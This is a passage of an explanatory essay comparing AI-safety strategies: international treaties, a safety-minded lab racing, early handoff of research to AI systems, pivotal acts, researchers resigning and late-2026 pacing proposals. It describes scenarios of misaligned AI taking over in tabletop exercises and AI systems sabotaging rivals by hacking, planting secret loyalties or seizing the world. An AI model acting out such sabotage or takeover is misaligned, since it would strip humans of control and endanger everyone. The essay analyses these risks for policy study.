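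His team has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still went wrong. In roughly two games, the countries restricted computing power without making research transparent, so they learned little about alignment. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, the AI systems were aligned, but the US president used them to become a dictator. The exercises are useful for finding ways a deal could fail, but they cannot show how likely each failure is, because the players decide how the governments, companies and AI systems act.

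The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which could take decades. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

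Scher and colleagues accept that this would give up useful technology and the American lead, expose some secrets and create some openings for authoritarian control. It would also have to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for an agreement.

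Supporters of the two proposals disagree mainly about what would last. Kokotajlo expects a full shutdown to break down eventually, but says he might switch to it if it proved more feasible and stable. One of his team told a commenter that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts Plan A would work as written, because people who study alignment with AI help are likely to converge on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. Both proposals need inspectors whom both sides trust and an inventory of the world's chips, so their supporters could work together for some time before having to choose.

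Many people reject Plan A's premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz reports that this is the loudest objection to the plan, and he agrees that anyone who rejects the premise should oppose the plan. Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, defends proposing it even though it is unlikely to succeed. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would help, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

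### A safety-minded company at the front

Anthropic's strategy assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. If so, it may be better for a company that takes the danger seriously to be among the leaders, where it can study the most capable systems and influence governments and rivals. This kind of bet has long divided people who worry about AI. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* includes "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four kinds of helpful work, but notes that many of its likely readers assume such projects do more harm than good.

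A careful company's bet on joining the AI race succeeds only if the company takes the lead, keeps it until the decisive moment, and then uses it for safety, all without speeding up its competitors too much. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50% if the leader pauses for safety and 30% if it doesn't. Suppose also that the careful company has a one-in-three chance of leading at the decisive moment, but that its joining lowers both chances by four percentage points. If it is certain to pause when it leads, joining raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 30% to about 33%. If it is only 50% likely to pause, joining lowers the overall chance to about 29%.

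Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause therefore affects the central argument for the company. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and criticised it for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

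A company in Anthropic's position can reply that pausing on its own would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, as the race models suggest. Greenblatt and Larsen consider such a pause, which they call "self immolation". A leading developer would stop making its systems more capable, put everything into safety, let others overtake it and offer them its safety results. This sacrifice would also signal to governments that the danger is real. Rivals might ignore the results, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn companies that this objection could be self-serving. They think chief executives are very unlikely to accept the idea, although it might turn out to have been the moral choice.

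This strategy's failure may be hard to notice, because a careful company that has lost the race, or no longer intends to pause, can keep publishing useful safety research while adding to the pressure on everyone else. The company can stop at any time, but stopping would not restore the months of preparation that the rest of the world lost because of its progress.

### Handing over early

Handoff means letting AI systems take over safety research and strategic decisions without humans checking each step. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt argues for doing this early. He focuses mainly on a developer that has little time and faces dangers it cannot control, such as a reckless competitor.

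Suppose the competitor is three months from building a dangerous system, and human researchers would need 25 years to make the situation safe. The work would have to go a hundred times faster to finish in time. If humans have to understand and approve everything, AI systems might speed it up tenfold, so only a tenth of it would be done in time. Without human checks, many AI systems that each think fifty times as fast as a person might finish it all.

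Greenblatt recommends handing the work over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability it requires, roughly the level of top human experts. More capable systems are harder to align and could do more damage, and waiting for them uses up lead time. He doubts their extra speed would help much. Humans would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handoff, so once the work itself takes only weeks, speeding it up further saves little.

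The first systems could be imperfect and still make their successors better aligned and wiser, as long as they were aligned and wise enough themselves. Meanwhile, they would keep humans in charge of long-term questions such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt gives such systems more than a 90% chance of managing the risks if they get a good start and a lead of perhaps a month. But if a developer had only a 40% chance of a good start, and a bad start meant disaster, the overall chance of success would be about 36%.

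Greenblatt is not sure how easy it is to create systems that reliably improve their successors, or whether it is possible at all. He calls the risks of a rushed handoff "huge" and would much prefer more time. But he says that if time were short enough, handing over might be the best option even if the systems were probably misaligned. That would be a last resort, and earlier failures to slow down would be the reason for the poor odds.

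The workload argument has other weak points. It assumes a leader willing to slow down for safety, and it depends on estimates of several quantities that nobody has measured. It also treats a catastrophe next month as no worse than one in six months, but a disastrous early handoff would remove the chance that a government steps in or the competitor fails in the meantime.

Avoiding a deliberate handoff may be no safer. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to keep humans nominally in charge while making systems more capable, until the humans can no longer follow what is happening. The companies would then have handed over control without choosing when or testing whether the systems were ready. A less drastic alternative is a partial handoff, in which AI systems take over some tasks and humans keep the others. People can reverse a partial handoff if it goes badly, whereas they probably cannot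 take control back after a complete handoff to misaligned systems. But a partial handoff is slower, and the case for handing over control rests on speed.

Plan A also leads to a handoff, around 2040. Like Greenblatt, Plan A expects that humans will eventually rely on AI systems for the hardest safety work. The slowdown is meant to give people about a decade to prepare for the handoff instead of a few months.

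### One actor stops everyone else

A pivotal act is an action by one actor that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI. A common example is using a powerful AI system to disable all the world's other AI chips. The idea appeals to people who expect that, by default, different developers will launch AI systems one after another, because one safe launch does not help if the next is unsafe.

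Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways that a leading company's AI systems might deal with its rivals after a handoff. The systems could share an alignment method cheap enough for everyone to use, stay ahead of all competitors, persuade governments to impose rules, or sabotage other projects. Sabotage is the closest to a pivotal act. It could involve hacking rivals, planting secret loyalties in their AI systems or, at the extreme, taking over the world.

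An act of this kind needs a system that can defeat every rival's defences, including those of secret projects, and still obeys its owner. It also depends on nuclear-armed governments not responding with war, and on the winners giving up their power or using it well. If any of this goes wrong, the result could be a war, a permanent dictatorship or a misaligned system with the weapons meant for its rivals. These outcomes would be irreversible, unlike the loss of the chips, which engineers could later replace.

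Preparing for a pivotal act can do harm even if nobody carries it out. A government that suspects a foreign company of planning to disable its computers has good reason to hurry its own project or strike first. If several actors could carry out a pivotal act, the unilateralist's curse applies. Yudkowsky's warning about people who justify extreme acts by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise also applies.

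Plan A includes a similar power to destroy computers, but both governments agree to it in advance, each can use it against the other, and they would do so only if the deal broke down. That makes it a deterrent, although a false accusation of cheating could still lead to its use.

### Leaving the frontier companies

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The month before, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's safety culture "broken".

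The default for a safety researcher at one of these companies is to stay and make each new model somewhat safer. Leaving is better if it does more good than that work would have. Departures can make it harder for a company to recruit, or to reassure the public that its experts trust it. Former employees can also speak more freely and use their knowledge to help regulators or independent evaluators.

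If safety staff resign in protest and the company doesn't slow down, it continues at the same speed with a weaker safety team. The most worried employees are the most likely to leave, so those who remain may object less to dangerous decisions. Losing a few people would probably do little damage, because the company could replace them. If most of a safety team left within a few months, the damage could be severe, but the pressure on the company would also be much greater. People who leave can sometimes return, but they immediately lose access to unreleased models and may not regain their influence.

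Bengio's advice conflicts with the lower half of Greenblatt's scale. Plan C needs capable safety staff at the leading company, and under Plan D a small group of insiders may be the only people working on the problem. The conflict is stronger where management listens, because an employee who can delay a release gives up more influence by leaving than one whose reports are ignored. Staff can also apply pressure without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

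### Long shots and all-in gambles

Some of the five bets change category as they progress. Asking for a treaty is much less risky than relying on one, and a company can compete for years before it launches anything that could eliminate humanity's other options.

| Bet | What failure costs | Can people undo it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning for a halt or slowdown | Time, money and political goodwill | Yes | Long shot |
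| Relying on a signed treaty | A faster race, possibly with more chips | Partly, if they destroy the new chips | Long shot if the exit works |
| A safety-minded company racing to the front | Less time for everyone | It can stop, but the lost time is gone | Long shot at first, all-in at launch |
| Full early handoff | Loss of human control | Probably not | All-in gamble |
| Pivotal act | War, dictatorship or loss of control | No | All-in gamble |
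| Staff leaving | Weaker safety teams | Mostly, if few leave | Long shot, unless most leave |

The third row is the easiest to misjudge, because a long shot can turn into an all-in gamble without anyone deciding that it should. The company may never face a decision that looks final, since no single training run commits it to the gamble. By the time it has a system that could take control, it may also have investors, customers and a rival a few weeks behind, all of which make stopping harder.

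### Which bets spoil the others

Campaigning for a treaty combines well with most of the other bets. Former employees can tell governments what inspectors should look for, and a leading company that asks for limits on itself is more persuasive than an outsider. A slowdown would also make any later handoff safer by allowing more time to prepare.

Racing to the front is harder to combine with a treaty. Scher and colleagues warn that further progress could make their agreement less effective, so a company that contributes to that progress weakens the agreement it may be asking for. The race also gives each government more reason to doubt the other's restraint. Early handoff fits better with a race, since it requires a responsible leader with time to spare. But combining the two works only if the company wins, slows down and then hands over to systems that turn out to be trustworthy.

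Pivotal acts do the most damage to the alternatives. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to a treaty that would raise the chance of a good outcome from 30% to 85%. If news of a company's secret plan cut the chance of a treaty to 5%, the overall chance of a good outcome would fall by almost three percentage points before the company had done anything. The plan would have to add more than that to improve the overall chance.

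The order of the bets also matters. People who fail to secure a treaty can still attempt an early handoff, but if they attempt the handoff first and lose control, they can no longer negotiate. Trying the reversible bets first keeps the others available, as long as it does not use up the lead time a handoff would need.

### The cautious alternatives of late 2026

By the end of 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies were proposing limits. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before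 using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A fixed wait slows progress by a larger percentage the faster AI improves. If developers produced a much stronger model every 180 days, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 255 days and slow progress by about 30%. If AI systems were doing most of the research and had cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it to 105 days and slow progress by about 70%. The rule would limit developers to fewer than five such models a year, however good AI systems became at research.

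Whether that is slow enough depends on how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo thinks that three months is nowhere near enough to solve it, even with expert AI help, and that it will probably take more than a year. Amodei's wait has the more modest aim of giving evaluators time to examine a model. It would apply to every developer the law covers, so a careful company would not lose ground to domestic rivals by waiting, though foreign rivals could still catch up.

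OpenAI's proposal limits ability instead of speed. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The disagreement matters because a limit on ability is a kind of trigger, and it works only if the measure rises as the danger does.

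These proposals are cautious in that they are gradual and mostly reversible. A government that found a 90-day wait too long could shorten it. Some people still see the proposals as a power grab. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit.

Pacing laws could also be the first step towards a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. His team's list of early measures includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies may use for research, for example to 20%. Scher and colleagues also describe stages that build up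 gradually to a full halt. People who expect modest rules to be enough can therefore support many of the same laws for now as people who think only a halt will work.
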